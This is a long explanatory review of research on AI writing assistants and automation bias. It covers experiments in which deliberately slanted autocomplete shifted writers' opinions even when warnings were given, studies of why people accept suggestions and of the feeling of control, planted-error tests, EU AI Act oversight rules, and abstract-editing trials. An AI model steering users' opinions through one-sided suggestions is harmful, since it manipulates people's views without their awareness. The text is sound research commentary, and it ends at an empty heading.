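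Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of writers who shared the assistant's opinion thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed with it. Even among those who disagreed, only 15% said the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise. People were still somewhat selective, accepting more suggestions when the assistant probably shared their view. Their earlier views are uncertain because Jakesch and colleagues asked about them only after the essay, to avoid committing people to a position beforehand, and by then the assistant had slightly shifted the answers.

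### How a suggestion gets into an essay

For the interviews, Bhat and colleagues used the same writing platform and topic, with another one-sided assistant based on GPT-3. Each participant wrote an essay and then watched a replay of the session, including every suggestion, during a video call of 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewer paused the replay at key moments to ask what the participant had been thinking. From these accounts, Bhat and colleagues built a three-step model of "reactive writing".

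The model begins with attention capture. People usually start an essay by searching their memory for something to say, and they stop typing while they do so. That pause triggered the assistant's suggestions. One participant, a trained writer, said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Copilot's users had rejected most suggestions that appeared while they were thinking about what to write next, but several of these essay writers found the grey text hard to ignore. Suggestions may divert an essay about social media more easily than a half-written function because the essay has no fixed next step.

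In the next step, inclusion by agreement, participants reading a suggestion asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which is easier than deciding what they thought about social media. Some accepted anything that did not contradict their argument. One had planned a mostly positive essay but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong".

Finally, participants personalised the sentences they accepted. They shortened them, replaced "however" with "but" and added examples from their own lives, but usually kept the original point. One deleted the first word of "overall, social media is good for society", which softened the claim but did not remove it. Similarly, the architect might change "We will send the revised plans" to "I'll send you the new drawings" and feel that she had made the sentence hers, even though she had left "Friday" unchanged.

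Rejected suggestions could also influence an essay. Two participants disagreed with a suggestion and wrote a counter-argument, so the suggestion still determined their subject. These cases would count as rejections in an acceptance rate.

### Four reasons for accepting

Bhat and colleagues identified four kinds of reasons participants had for accepting text. Most people said they broadly agreed with it. Neither automation bias nor a default effect is needed to explain this, since a careful writer would also accept a sentence she agreed with. But the interviews also showed that some people required little agreement. Several accepted sentences they would not have written themselves, or points that had not occurred to them.

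Other participants admired the prose. "The sentences were perfectly constructed!" said one, who thought the vocabulary made the text sound like the work of someone who had researched the subject. Processing fluency and automation bias are hard to separate here, because the participant trusted the source more for writing well. An experiment that changed only the stated author might miss this effect, because the text would be just as polished under a human name.

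Participants also accepted text to save effort. Judging a finished sentence was easier than remembering an experience and turning it into an argument, and once a sentence was good enough, they had little reason to look for a better one. Bhat and colleagues call this satisficing.

The remaining reason was that people treated suggestions as defaults. "For me, suggestions are more like a default," said one. Another spoke of leaving a suggestion in if it seemed right, and a third of wanting to get rid of the suggested text, although suggestions were not yet part of the essay. People may feel that suggested text is already in place, in which case an inline suggestion could influence them partly as a default does from the moment it appears. That influence cannot have been overwhelming in the 2023 experiment, where people wrote most sentences without help.

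Interviews of this kind are better evidence of what people noticed than of why they accepted a suggestion. Someone who keeps a suggested sentence because it is already there may sincerely say that she kept it because she agreed with it. The interview guide includes a statement that participants need not justify their decisions, yet its sample questions include "Why did you accept this suggestion?" Interviewers were also supposed to let participants point out similarities between a suggestion and their next sentence, and then ask about inspiration. That could prompt participants to see an influence they would not otherwise have reported.

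### Trust, resistance and the feeling of control

Two participants came to trust the assistant more as they wrote. One read each suggestion in full until about the fourth sentence of the essay, then began pressing Tab to accept suggestions as soon as they appeared. Of the behavior described in the interviews, this is the closest to automation bias, and it resembles the gradual decline in checking that Parasuraman and Manzey described.

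Even so, it's unclear how much the participant missed. If Tab accepted one word at a time, as in the 2023 version, they could have read the rest of the sentence while adding it. Nobody planted a plainly unsuitable suggestion later in the essay to see whether they would have stopped.

Three participants, by contrast, found the assistant intrusive. One noticed how positive its suggestions were and disagreed with them. Another thought them unoriginal. The trained writer, who wanted to open with an overview while the assistant went straight to examples, typed fast to keep new suggestions from appearing. All three resisted because the suggestions clashed with their opinions, standards or plans, and none described a habit of checking carefully. They might have resisted less if the assistant had suited them better. Even the participant who disliked the positive slant accepted a few suggestions,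 partly to see how the tool worked.

Most participants felt in control because they could refuse a suggestion or change it later. One noticed that the essay had moved away from their original neutral position but was comfortable with this because they could always have taken the text back. Another denied having been influenced "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions", but the suggestions they did use could still have influenced them. Bhat and colleagues think this feeling of control may explain why people were comfortable accepting slanted text. The interviews can't test that explanation, or whether feeling in control protects anyone from influence, because they include no comparable group who felt less free to edit.

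### How much text people accepted, and what they wrote about

For the larger analysis, Bhat and colleagues removed damaged, incomplete and unusual sessions from the 2023 logs. That left 1,291 essays, 462 written without an assistant and 829 with one available. In those 829, an average of about 31% of the text was accepted from the assistant. The median writer accepted 28 words of a 112-word essay, or 25%.

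They saved much less time than these shares suggest. People without an assistant took 269 seconds on average, and people with one took 248 or 250, a saving of about 7.5%. For the median writer the saving was about 10%. (The statistics reported for the difference in averages imply a sample of about 1,515, which is more than the 1,291 sessions in the analysis and slightly more than the original experiment had.)

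Suggestions were on screen for 109 to 112 seconds per essay. When Bhat and colleagues simulated the same display in essays written without an assistant, suggestions would have appeared for only 72 seconds. They interpret the extra time, nearly 40 seconds, as the minimum people spent evaluating suggestions. Some of it may have gone to waiting for the text, which appeared letter by letter, and pressing Tab for each word. But the extra time is evidence against the idea that most people accepted text blindly. They seem to have read the suggestions and then considered whether they were acceptable.

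Bhat and colleagues traced ideas as well as wording by using language models to sort suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as privacy, mental health and misinformation. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the essays written with it. Sentences that people typed themselves accounted for about half of that 14.5%.

Bhat and colleagues found that seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when they counted only text that people had typed themselves. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a topic would otherwise appear in 20% of essays, the first increase would raise that to about 50% and the second to about 29%.

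These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had typed. Someone who begins a sentence about cyberbullying is likely to get a suggestion about cyberbullying, and the essay would have covered the topic anyway. This objection applies especially to the 1.65, which includes sentences people typed before the suggestion appeared. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. A better estimate would count only topics the assistant raised first, which should be possible because the logs record the order of events.

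The comparison between randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, while those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. The assistant's slant therefore changed what people wrote about. The comparison doesn't show whether people followed the suggestions because a machine had made them, because the suggestions appeared at the cursor or because the ideas were easy to develop.

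### Whether the essays show either bias

Bhat and colleagues suggest a possible default effect when they report the interviews, and their discussion adds automation bias, satisficing and processing fluency as other known effects that might explain what they found. All four fit the findings, but neither the 2023 experiment nor the interviews varied anything that would distinguish between them. Everyone who saw suggestions saw them at the cursor, knew they came from a writing assistant and could refuse them with the same ease.

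Automation bias is the hardest to establish, because nobody can say how reliable an assistant is on whether social media is good for society. Researchers could estimate a flawed-acceptance rate for opinions by asking people beforehand which statements they believed, then counting how many suggestions they accepted that contradicted those beliefs. The assistant's strong slant is another limitation. Bhat and colleagues warn that it may make these patterns look more common than they are with more neutral tools.

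Other experiments come closer to isolating a cause. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) gave all participants the same interface, in which short suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared in light grey and Tab accepted them. Participants relied on the AI less when the experimenters presented it as having values. A default effect based only on where the suggestions appeared and how much effort it took to accept them would not explain this difference, since neither changed. But the framing may have made people wary of the AI's motives, which is different from doubting its accuracy.

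*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes a tool that marks each suggestion with a small tag instead of showing it at the cursor. Writers had to click the tag to see the suggestion. They ignored 641 of 1,100 tags (58%) and went on writing. This is consistent with attention capture, because people can leave a tag closed but can hardly avoid reading a sentence that appears where they are looking. It isn't a direct test, because nobody compared the same suggestions in both positions.

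In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) removed much of the incentive to save effort. They had 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom rate their agreement with political propositions, list their reasons and write a full paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then generated another paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the writers had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own for communicating their opinion in 63% of 4,503 cases.

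By that point the writers had already finished a paragraph of their own, so choosing the AI's saved them no work. Neither paragraph was an obvious default. The preference is easier to explain by the quality of the AI's prose or the way it put the writer's case. In 52% of the cases where writers preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Yet readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, when AI was involved.

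The low rate of editing is harder to interpret. A default effect may have contributed, since the AI's paragraph was already in front of the writers and changing it took effort. But these models had worked from the writer's own rating, reasons or paragraph, so many of the paragraphs may have needed little correction. The 2023 assistant, by contrast, argued for its side regardless of what the writer believed.

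### Finished answers and outlines

If people accept text partly because it is ready to use, they should take more from a finished answer than from an outline they must fill in. A result in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) seems to support this. In the study, 47 people read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years" and completed two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion in a panel and one without.

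In the analytical task, participants had to judge whether the wanted man had been wise to keep the appointment. Those who got help saw a complete one-paragraph answer. In the creative task, participants had to rewrite the final scene from the policeman's point of view, and those who got help saw a five-point outline with a suggested focus. Welzel and Vincent checked both suggestions for accuracy beforehand, so the experiment did not measure how often people accept flawed suggestions.

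They measured how closely each response resembled the suggestion for that task. As a baseline, they also compared the suggestion with responses by people who had not seen it, because two texts about the same story will share some words anyway. Their simplest measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words found in either. The table gives the averages for this and two other measures. On all three, a higher number means a closer match.

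| Measure | Finished answer: not seen | Finished answer: seen | Outline: not seen | Outline: seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (Jaccard) | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Similar wording and grammar | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Matching positive or negative tone | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

The finished answer produced statistically significant increases in all three measures, while the outline did so only for tone. A fourth measure, similarity in meaning, did not rise significantly in either task. The effects on wording were small in absolute terms. If a response and the finished answer each contained 100 different words, they would share about 19 on average when the writer had not seen the answer and 23 when the writer had, so few people can have copied the whole paragraph.

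The comparison between formats has a serious weakness, which Welzel and Vincent acknowledge. Everyone who saw a finished answer was analysing the story, and everyone who saw an outline was writing fiction. There are far fewer sensible points to make in an analysis than ways to write a scene, so the tasks alone could explain why responses stayed closer to the finished answer.

The measures also favour the finished answer over the outline. Welzel and Vincent compared the creative responses with the outline's bullet points, such as a note to begin with the policeman's emotions as he arrives. A writer could follow all five points in order and share hardly any words with them. More people reported using the outline (22) than the finished answer (15), in groups of almost the same size. People may have taken wording from the finished answer and structure from the outline, and the scores would mainly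 reflect the wording.

The suggestion didn't save time in either task. People with the finished answer took 18.2 minutes on average, compared with 15.2 for people without it, and people with the outline took 20.9 minutes, compared with 16.3 without it. With so few participants, either difference could be due to chance. But the suggestion was in a separate panel, so people had to type or paste anything they wanted from it instead of just pressing Tab. To separate the effect of the format from that of the task, an experiment would need to offer both a finished answer and an outline for each task, and to judge how far people followed the ideas as well as the words.

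## Warnings and the sense of control

The 2023 essay experiment did not establish whether the assistants persuaded people only by giving them arguments they had not thought of, or whether people would have resisted the slant if someone had told them about it. Some of the same researchers took up both questions in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in Science Advances in March 2026. Mor Naaman, the senior author, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that they returned to the subject because autocomplete had been less common three years earlier and offered only short completions, whereas Gmail now suggests entire emails.

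### Two experiments on political questions

In a study described in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether schools should use standardised tests, whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote alone, while others had autocomplete that the researchers had set up to favour one side. When one participant began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", the autocomplete added that it should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

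Afterwards, participants answered the question they had written about on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure". Those who had seen biased suggestions averaged almost half a point closer to the assistant's side than those who had not. This difference could mean that about half the writers moved one point and the rest did not move, or that fewer writers moved further.

Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. But a survey answer is very different from a vote, and people who have just argued about an issue may report whichever argument they thought about most recently.

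To test whether the arguments alone changed people's opinions, the researchers also gave some people the arguments already written out. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that autocomplete had a stronger effect, so new information can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think people persuade themselves, because with autocomplete they are in effect writing the biased view as their own, and earlier psychology research has found that this can change attitudes. But the two conditions may differ in other ways, since people can skim a list of arguments but see autocomplete suggestions while they are looking for something to say.

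### Influence without acceptance

The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions, although they would have looked like the most independent writers in the experiment if judged only by how many suggestions they accepted.

People can accept text without being influenced by it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the architect deletes the whole draft, including "Friday", and writes her own reply. Because the draft was about when the plans would arrive, she writes two careful sentences about that and forgets that the client also asked what the staircase would cost. She has accepted none of the text, but it has still determined the subject of her email. On another day she might accept "Kind regards" from the same program without changing her mind about anything.

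Software can record whether each person accepts a suggestion, but measuring the influence of suggestions requires a comparison with people who never saw them. Nobody can observe what the architect would have written without the draft.

The result for people who accepted no suggestions is less secure than the overall result. Although the researchers decided who saw suggestions, accepting them was up to the writers, so those who refused them all may have been unusual. Some may have disagreed with the assistant from the start, which would hide part of its influence. Others may have already agreed with it so firmly that they needed no help, which would exaggerate its influence.

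Self-persuasion is also harder to use as an explanation for these writers, because they never put the assistant's sentences into their essays. But Bhat and colleagues' analysis of essay topics suggests that they may have made the same points in their own words.

### Why the warnings failed

The researchers also warned some participants to be careful, either before or after they wrote. Neither warning reduced the shift, as Naaman told Scientific American.

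Descriptions of the warnings vary. Science News likens one to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, Scientific American describes a warning about misinformation, and Naaman recalls telling people that the AI was biased. These warnings would prompt different kinds of checking. A reader who expects mistakes looks for false statements, but the argument from the Eighth Amendment contains none that a quick search would expose. A reader who expects bias looks for the right problem but still has to recognise the bias in the text.

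Most participants did not recognise the imbalance. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Many of the suggestions may well have been reasonable individually. The imbalance came from the arguments the assistant left out, which readers can't discover by checking a sentence, however carefully they do it. Someone who has been warned may read a sensible sentence, find nothing wrong with it and conclude that the warning doesn't apply.

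The rule for an economy of checking implies the same. A warning raises p, the reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw, but does not change d, the chance of finding it. If d is close to zero, checking is still a waste of time, however alarming the warning. Printing "Verify" on every directive did not help the students in the flight simulator, even though the errors were easy to find.

A warning that comes after the essay is also too late to change how the writer reads the suggestions. She has to correct her opinion instead, which is hard to do if she hasn't noticed that it moved or doesn't know how far.

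These results count against a simple version of automation bias, in which people adopt the assistant's view because they overrate the assistant. If that were the main cause, warning people that the assistant was biased should have weakened its influence. However, many people thought the suggestions were balanced, so the warnings may not have lowered their trust. The finding also concerns people's attitudes rather than how much text they accepted. A warning could make people accept less text and still leave their opinions just as easily influenced, because people who accepted no suggestions also shifted their views.

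### Why being able to refuse might make people accept more

Participants in these experiments could reject any suggestion. Most of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed said this made them feel in control, and that feeling may partly explain why they accepted so much.

When a writer can delete a sentence at any time, accepting it doesn't feel like a decision. She can judge it later, so she looks at it less closely than she would if it were final. She loses nothing if she comes back to it, but if she doesn't, the sentence stays, and being able to change it has only made her comfortable. Copilot users sometimes accepted code this way, planning to check it later.

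Editing can have the same effect, because a suggestion that a writer has reworded feels like her own. But she has only chosen among the ideas the assistant offered, with no say in which ones it offered.

The argument therefore consists of two claims: that a feeling of control makes people more willing to use what a machine produces, and that it makes them worse at rejecting output they should reject. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

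Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested the first claim in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They paid people to forecast students' scores on a standardised test as accurately as possible. Participants chose between using their own forecasts and using those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. In one of the three experiments, fewer than half chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points, about 70% chose it. The share was about the same when the limit was five points or two.

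An adjustment of two points gives people almost no power over the forecast. Participants seem to have wanted some say in the result but not to have cared much how large it was. In another experiment, people who could modify the model's forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better at forecasting than they were.

However, choosing the model was usually the right decision. It forecast more accurately than the participants did, so those who could adjust it got better results because they used it more. The experiments show that a little control can overcome an unhelpful reluctance to use a machine. They don't show that control makes people keep bad output, because participants chose a method for a whole series of forecasts and did not judge flawed ones individually. The experiments also compared people who could adjust the model with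 people who could change nothing, and that comparison has no close counterpart in ordinary writing software, where an essay writer can change every word.

### What writers count as control

Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, found that even controls with no effect could give writers a sense of control. They built three writing assistants that looked different but worked in nearly the same way. Each sent the writer's text to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and added a continuation of about 100 words. One resembled a chat with a robot, one had a single button with a sparkling quill, and the third, Autowrite, had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity, none of which had any effect.

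Eighteen people with creative writing experience, half of them professionals, each used one of the programs for 15 minutes and then gave an interview. Of the six who used Autowrite, five said its menus and sliders were important to their control over the text. One of them, who would not normally use such a program, said that having more control "lowers my resistance, shall I say, to using it."

Only the text already on the page steered all three programs, and only five of the 18 writers mentioned using it to steer them. The writers' sense of control thus depended much more on the options they saw on the screen than on what affected the output.

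The study's title comes from a participant's story about ready-made pancake batter in the 1950s. He said cooks felt that adding only water was cheating, so the makers told them to add an egg that the recipe didn't need. Writers also judged whether the work was theirs by what they had contributed. For some it was enough that the ideas were their own, while professionals tended to care more about the words, and others wanted to have put in enough effort. One user of the chat version felt in control "because I actually deleted a few sentences".

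The interviews had few participants and did not measure how much flawed text they kept, so they cannot show that false controls lead to careless acceptance. They do suggest an experiment in which all writers get the same suggestions, some of them flawed, and half the writers also get dummy sliders. The sliders would raise perceived agency without changing the text or anyone's power over it. If the flawed-acceptance rate also rose, the second claim would have direct support.

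Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, interviewed 15 writers about what they needed to feel in control. The writers wanted the final say, so they insisted on suggestions they could accept, reject or change, and objected to an AI that inserted text directly. They also wanted to be able to switch the AI off while concentrating, and one novelist wanted to switch off individual functions so that the AI would not correct deliberate rule-breaking.

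Reza and colleagues also reviewed 109 research papers on AI writing tools. All the systems left writers in editorial control in normal use, but none had a switch for turning the AI off. The people whose opinions shifted in the Science Advances experiments also had editorial control, so it isn't enough to prevent influence. An off switch, by contrast, would let writers avoid seeing suggestions at all.

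What writers most want to control also affects what they accept from AI without checking. Academics and other non-fiction writers mostly wanted to own the ideas and were happy to let AI handle the phrasing. Fiction writers wanted to own the sentences, and the novelist thought ideas were often "out in the ether culturally already". A writer with that attitude might rewrite every suggested sentence but keep the suggested point. Her acceptance rate would be zero and she would still feel that the work was hers, even though its subject came from the AI.

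Writers did not always want control, either. They gave up more of it when they were short of time, lacked confidence in a skill or trusted the AI, and when the task mattered little. One writer would leave almost all the work on an unimportant email to the AI but only accept or reject its suggestions on an important project. This is how people should behave under the checking rule, provided that they judge correctly which emails are unimportant, which the architect may not have done.

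### Planted errors in a cover letter

These interviews are about people's sense of control. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did with an assistant's flawed suggestions, and tested whether they oversee the assistant better when they understand how it works. In aviation and driving, such understanding generally helps people notice failures and step in.

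Forty-eight people with little knowledge of AI writing tools had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. The program offered suggestions only when they pressed Tab, at most five at a time, and they could insert one of them. It put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. Participants could also type instructions to steer the suggestions.

Beforehand, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the program. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the program worked, for example that a language model generates candidate suggestions and the program filters them before displaying any. Rismani and colleagues expected the second group to accept fewer flawed suggestions. The table shows the results, with the number of flawed suggestions scaled to a 300-word letter, the length the researchers had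 asked for.

| Average | Learned how to use the program | Also learned how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that led to an accepted suggestion | 65% | 69% |
| Accepted suggestions that contained an error | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Text that participants typed themselves | 61% | 58% |

Both groups were selective, since people choosing at random would have picked a flawed suggestion 40% of the time. Assuming that every request brought up five suggestions, the group with the short video accepted roughly 5% of flawed suggestions and 19% of sound ones, a discrimination of about 14 points. The other group accepted roughly 8% and 18%, a discrimination of about 10 points. These figures look low because nobody could accept more than one suggestion in five, so even someone who inserted a sound suggestion after every request would have a discrimination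 of only 33 points.

If anything, the group that knew more about the program did worse. The grammar checker Grammarly also found more mistakes in their finished letters, although human raters saw no difference in relevance, flow or tone. Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as a possible reason. The explanation may have made the program seem more competent, and people who heard it rated the program as easier to use.

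The evidence for a harmful effect is thin. The difference in flawed suggestions per word was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the difference in the flawed share of accepted suggestions was not (p = 0.084). Both analyses were exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Native English speakers made up 67% of the group that saw the short video and 42% of the group that saw the long one, and the difference per word was no longer significant after adjustment for native language (p = 0.073). In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with flawed suggestions making up 22% of those accepted after the short video and 11% after the long one. Any harmful effect may also have come from the longer video tiring people. It is safer to conclude only that explaining how the program worked did not make people better at rejecting its mistakes.

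Participants reported a strong sense of control, which they said came from being able to ask for suggestions when they wanted, ignore them, and edit anything they had inserted. This sense was about equally strong in both groups, so it cannot explain why one group accepted more flawed suggestions than the other. Participants still accepted flawed suggestions despite feeling in control, though most had noticed that the program made mistakes. Everyone had the same freedom, so the experiment did not test whether they would have checked more carefully with less of it.

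### When control does protect people

The cover letters also support the opposite view, that control protects people who use it. Participants accepted flawed suggestions much less often than chance would predict, and some corrected the mistake after inserting the text. They could have done neither if they had been required to send whatever the program produced. But the flaws were spelling and grammar mistakes, which Rismani and colleagues chose because they are easy to see and fix. Rejecting a misspelled sentence removes the problem completely, but a writer who rejects a slanted argument still has it in mind.

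A settled opinion might offer more protection. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that he knows the idea started with him. The habit is sensible, but the experiments did not test it. Earlier results are mixed. In a 2023 study, people accepted fewer suggestions from an assistant that probably disagreed with them, but the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues usually preferred the AI's paragraph to one they had already finished. That preference is weak evidence about whether people resist a slant, because the AI had worked from the writers' own views.

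Digital Watch reports that biased suggestions influenced participants of all political leanings in the Science Advances experiments. But people who share a leaning can differ in how firm their opinions are on a particular question. A conservative who has never thought about fracking may be easier to sway on it than one who has campaigned about it for ten years.

Another plausible safeguard is to supply suggestions only on request. The writer has then at least begun to think before she asks, and nothing interrupts her while she does. Participants in the cover-letter study liked this arrangement, but one felt less in control after she "just kept asking for suggestions". Writers tended to do this when they ran out of ideas or time. The study can't show whether asking protected anyone, because all the participants received suggestions only when they asked.

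A fair test would use the same biased suggestions for everyone. Some people would see them automatically and others only on request, and half of each group would first write a few lines of their own. The experimenter would need to record both the text people accepted and the opinions they reported afterwards, because a safeguard could reduce the suggestions' effect on one but not the other.

### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

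Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

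These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An ordinary email assistant is not a high-risk system, so Article 14 would not have covered the architect's draft. It could cover a program that helps a judge interpret the facts of a case.

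A company might try to satisfy the awareness requirement with an on-screen notice telling overseers that the system can be biased and that they should be careful. Regulators have reason to doubt that this would achieve much. In the Science Advances experiments, the opinions of participants who received a similar warning shifted as much as those of participants who didn't.

But those participants were members of the public writing about politics, and the Act requires organisations to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer may also have records to check the output against, as the architect had her client's message. The flight simulator is closer to that situation. Teaching people there about typical errors helped with false directives but not with unannounced events. Training may therefore help overseers catch wrong output without helping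 them notice what the output leaves out.

The cover-letter study doesn't discredit the requirement that overseers understand the system either. Its longer video explained how the program produced suggestions, while Article 14 is about what a system can do and where it fails. Understanding how a language model generates text doesn't necessarily help someone recognize which sentences to doubt.

Even if overseers caught every error, a system's output could still influence their judgment. Article 14 describes automation bias as relying too much on that output. A judge who rejects a program's summary and writes her own has not obviously relied on it, but the summary may already have determined which facts she considers important. Being able to override the program lets her control the text of her decision, but she can do so only after she has read the output.

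## Editing a scientific abstract with and without knowing that a machine wrote it

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing that a machine wrote a text changes how much people edit it. Participants edited either the published abstract of a scientific paper or an AI-generated abstract for the same paper, and only some of them learned whether a human or an AI had written it.

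If people edit AI-generated text lightly because they defer to machines, those who know that an AI wrote the abstract should change less of it than those who don't. If they edit it lightly because it reads well, they should do so even when they don't know where it came from. The essay writers who admired their assistant's prose all knew its source, so their interviews could not distinguish between these explanations.

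### How the trial worked

Hazra and colleagues chose 45 papers from leading computer science conferences in 2024. GPT-4o extracted about 1,000 words of key sentences from each paper, excluding the abstract, and wrote a new abstract from them.

The researchers recruited 300 people with a background in computer science through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and analysed the work of 297. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups, which differed in whether a human or a machine had written the abstracts and whether participants were told. Everyone edited three abstracts in a text box, with the excerpt beside it for checking. The software recorded each keystroke and blocked copying to make it harder for people to use a chatbot.

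Participants earned $15 for taking part and another $15 if one of their three abstracts, drawn at random, was accepted by at least two of its three reviewers. The reviewers, who also had relevant expertise, did not know who had written the draft. They scored from 0 to 100 how well the edited abstract did justice to the published one, and a score above 50 counted as acceptance. According to the trial's registration, *Accepted with Revisions* (Hazra, 2025), each reviewer judged 20 abstracts, and one of these, drawn at random, determined a bonus.

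The main measure was Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. If the architect corrected "Friday" to "Wednesday", the distance would be six. If she left the wrong day in place and added "thoroughly" and a space, it would be eleven. The distance therefore measures how much people changed, but not whether they changed anything important.

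### How much people edited

| Draft written by | What participants knew about the source | Average edit, in characters | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Nothing | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | A human wrote it | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | Nothing | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | An AI wrote it | 211 | 77.3% |

Participants who did not know the source of the abstracts changed 65 fewer characters in the AI-generated ones than in the human-written ones, a difference of 21% or 0.20 standard deviations (p = 0.029). Those who knew the source changed 37 fewer characters in the AI-generated abstracts, a difference of 15% or 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.138).

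Hazra and colleagues describe the amounts of editing as converging once people knew the source, but chance could easily account for the change. Based on the published averages, the gap shrank by about 28 characters, with a standard error of about 40. Finding a significant gap in one pair of groups but not in the other does not show that the gaps differ.

Most of the apparent narrowing came from the human abstracts. People changed 62 fewer characters in these when they knew that a human had written them (p = 0.045), perhaps because they were reluctant to change another researcher's work. The paper concludes that people edited AI-generated abstracts more when they knew the source, but the average it reports for these abstracts fell from 245 characters to 211.

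### Deference or ease of reading

Learning that AI had written the draft reduced editing by 14%, or 0.13 standard deviations. This comparison is the trial's most direct test for automation bias, because both groups worked on the same set of AI-generated drafts. Automation bias predicts a reduction, but this one was not significant (p = 0.176). Learning that a human had written the draft reduced editing by more, 20%, so if participants were deferring to the source, they deferred at least as much to humans as to AI.

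The trial can't rule out automation bias either. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from 85 fewer characters to 16 more, so knowing that an AI wrote the draft could have reduced editing by as much as a third. The reduction was larger among people who said they would use AI for writing (p = 0.030). This is the trial's best sign of automation bias, but Hazra and colleagues looked at many personal characteristics, and some were likely to show an apparent effect by chance.

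Participants who did not know the source edited the AI-generated abstracts less than the human ones. Processing fluency explains this more easily than automation bias, which could apply only if these participants had guessed that a machine was involved. They rated the AI-generated abstracts as more readable, at 73 out of 100 against 68 for the human ones, a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations.

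They may have suspected it, because everyone answered questions about generative AI before starting to edit. But readers are poor at identifying AI-generated abstracts. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked people with machine-learning expertise whether each abstract was written by a human, an AI, or a human with AI editing. Participants were right in 35 of 98 cases, about as often as if they had guessed, and recognised only three of the 33 abstracts written entirely by AI.

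In the editing trial, people who said they could often tell AI-generated text from human writing changed more characters in the unlabelled AI drafts than those who said they rarely or never could (257 against 158). The difference was no longer significant once Hazra and colleagues accounted for other characteristics, but it does not support the idea that people edited less when they suspected a machine had written the draft.

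The evidence that fluency reduces editing also has gaps. In one analysis, people who found an abstract more readable edited it much less (p < 0.001). A second analysis covered only 135 AI-generated abstracts and controlled for how confident people were that the unedited draft would be accepted. It found that readability made no significant difference (p = 0.99). Confidence and readability tend to go together, so controlling for confidence could hide the effect of readability. People also rated readability after editing, and those who had changed little might have rated the draft highly to justify that.

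The trial also does not separate how well an abstract reads from how good it is. GPT-4o wrote its abstracts from the same excerpts that participants used for checking, whereas the original authors drew on their whole study. A published abstract could therefore contain correct details that were missing from the excerpt, and a careful participant might have removed or rewritten them. An experiment to isolate the effect of fluency would need two versions of each abstract with the same content, one smooth and one clumsy.

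When they didn't know the source, participants with doctorates edited the AI-generated abstracts more than the human ones, the reverse of what everyone else did. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers see weaknesses in AI-generated prose that looks polished to others. In the checking rule, they would have a higher d, the chance of finding a flaw. But nobody graded the flaws in the drafts, so the extra editing could also reflect stronger opinions about style.

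### Whether people edited too little

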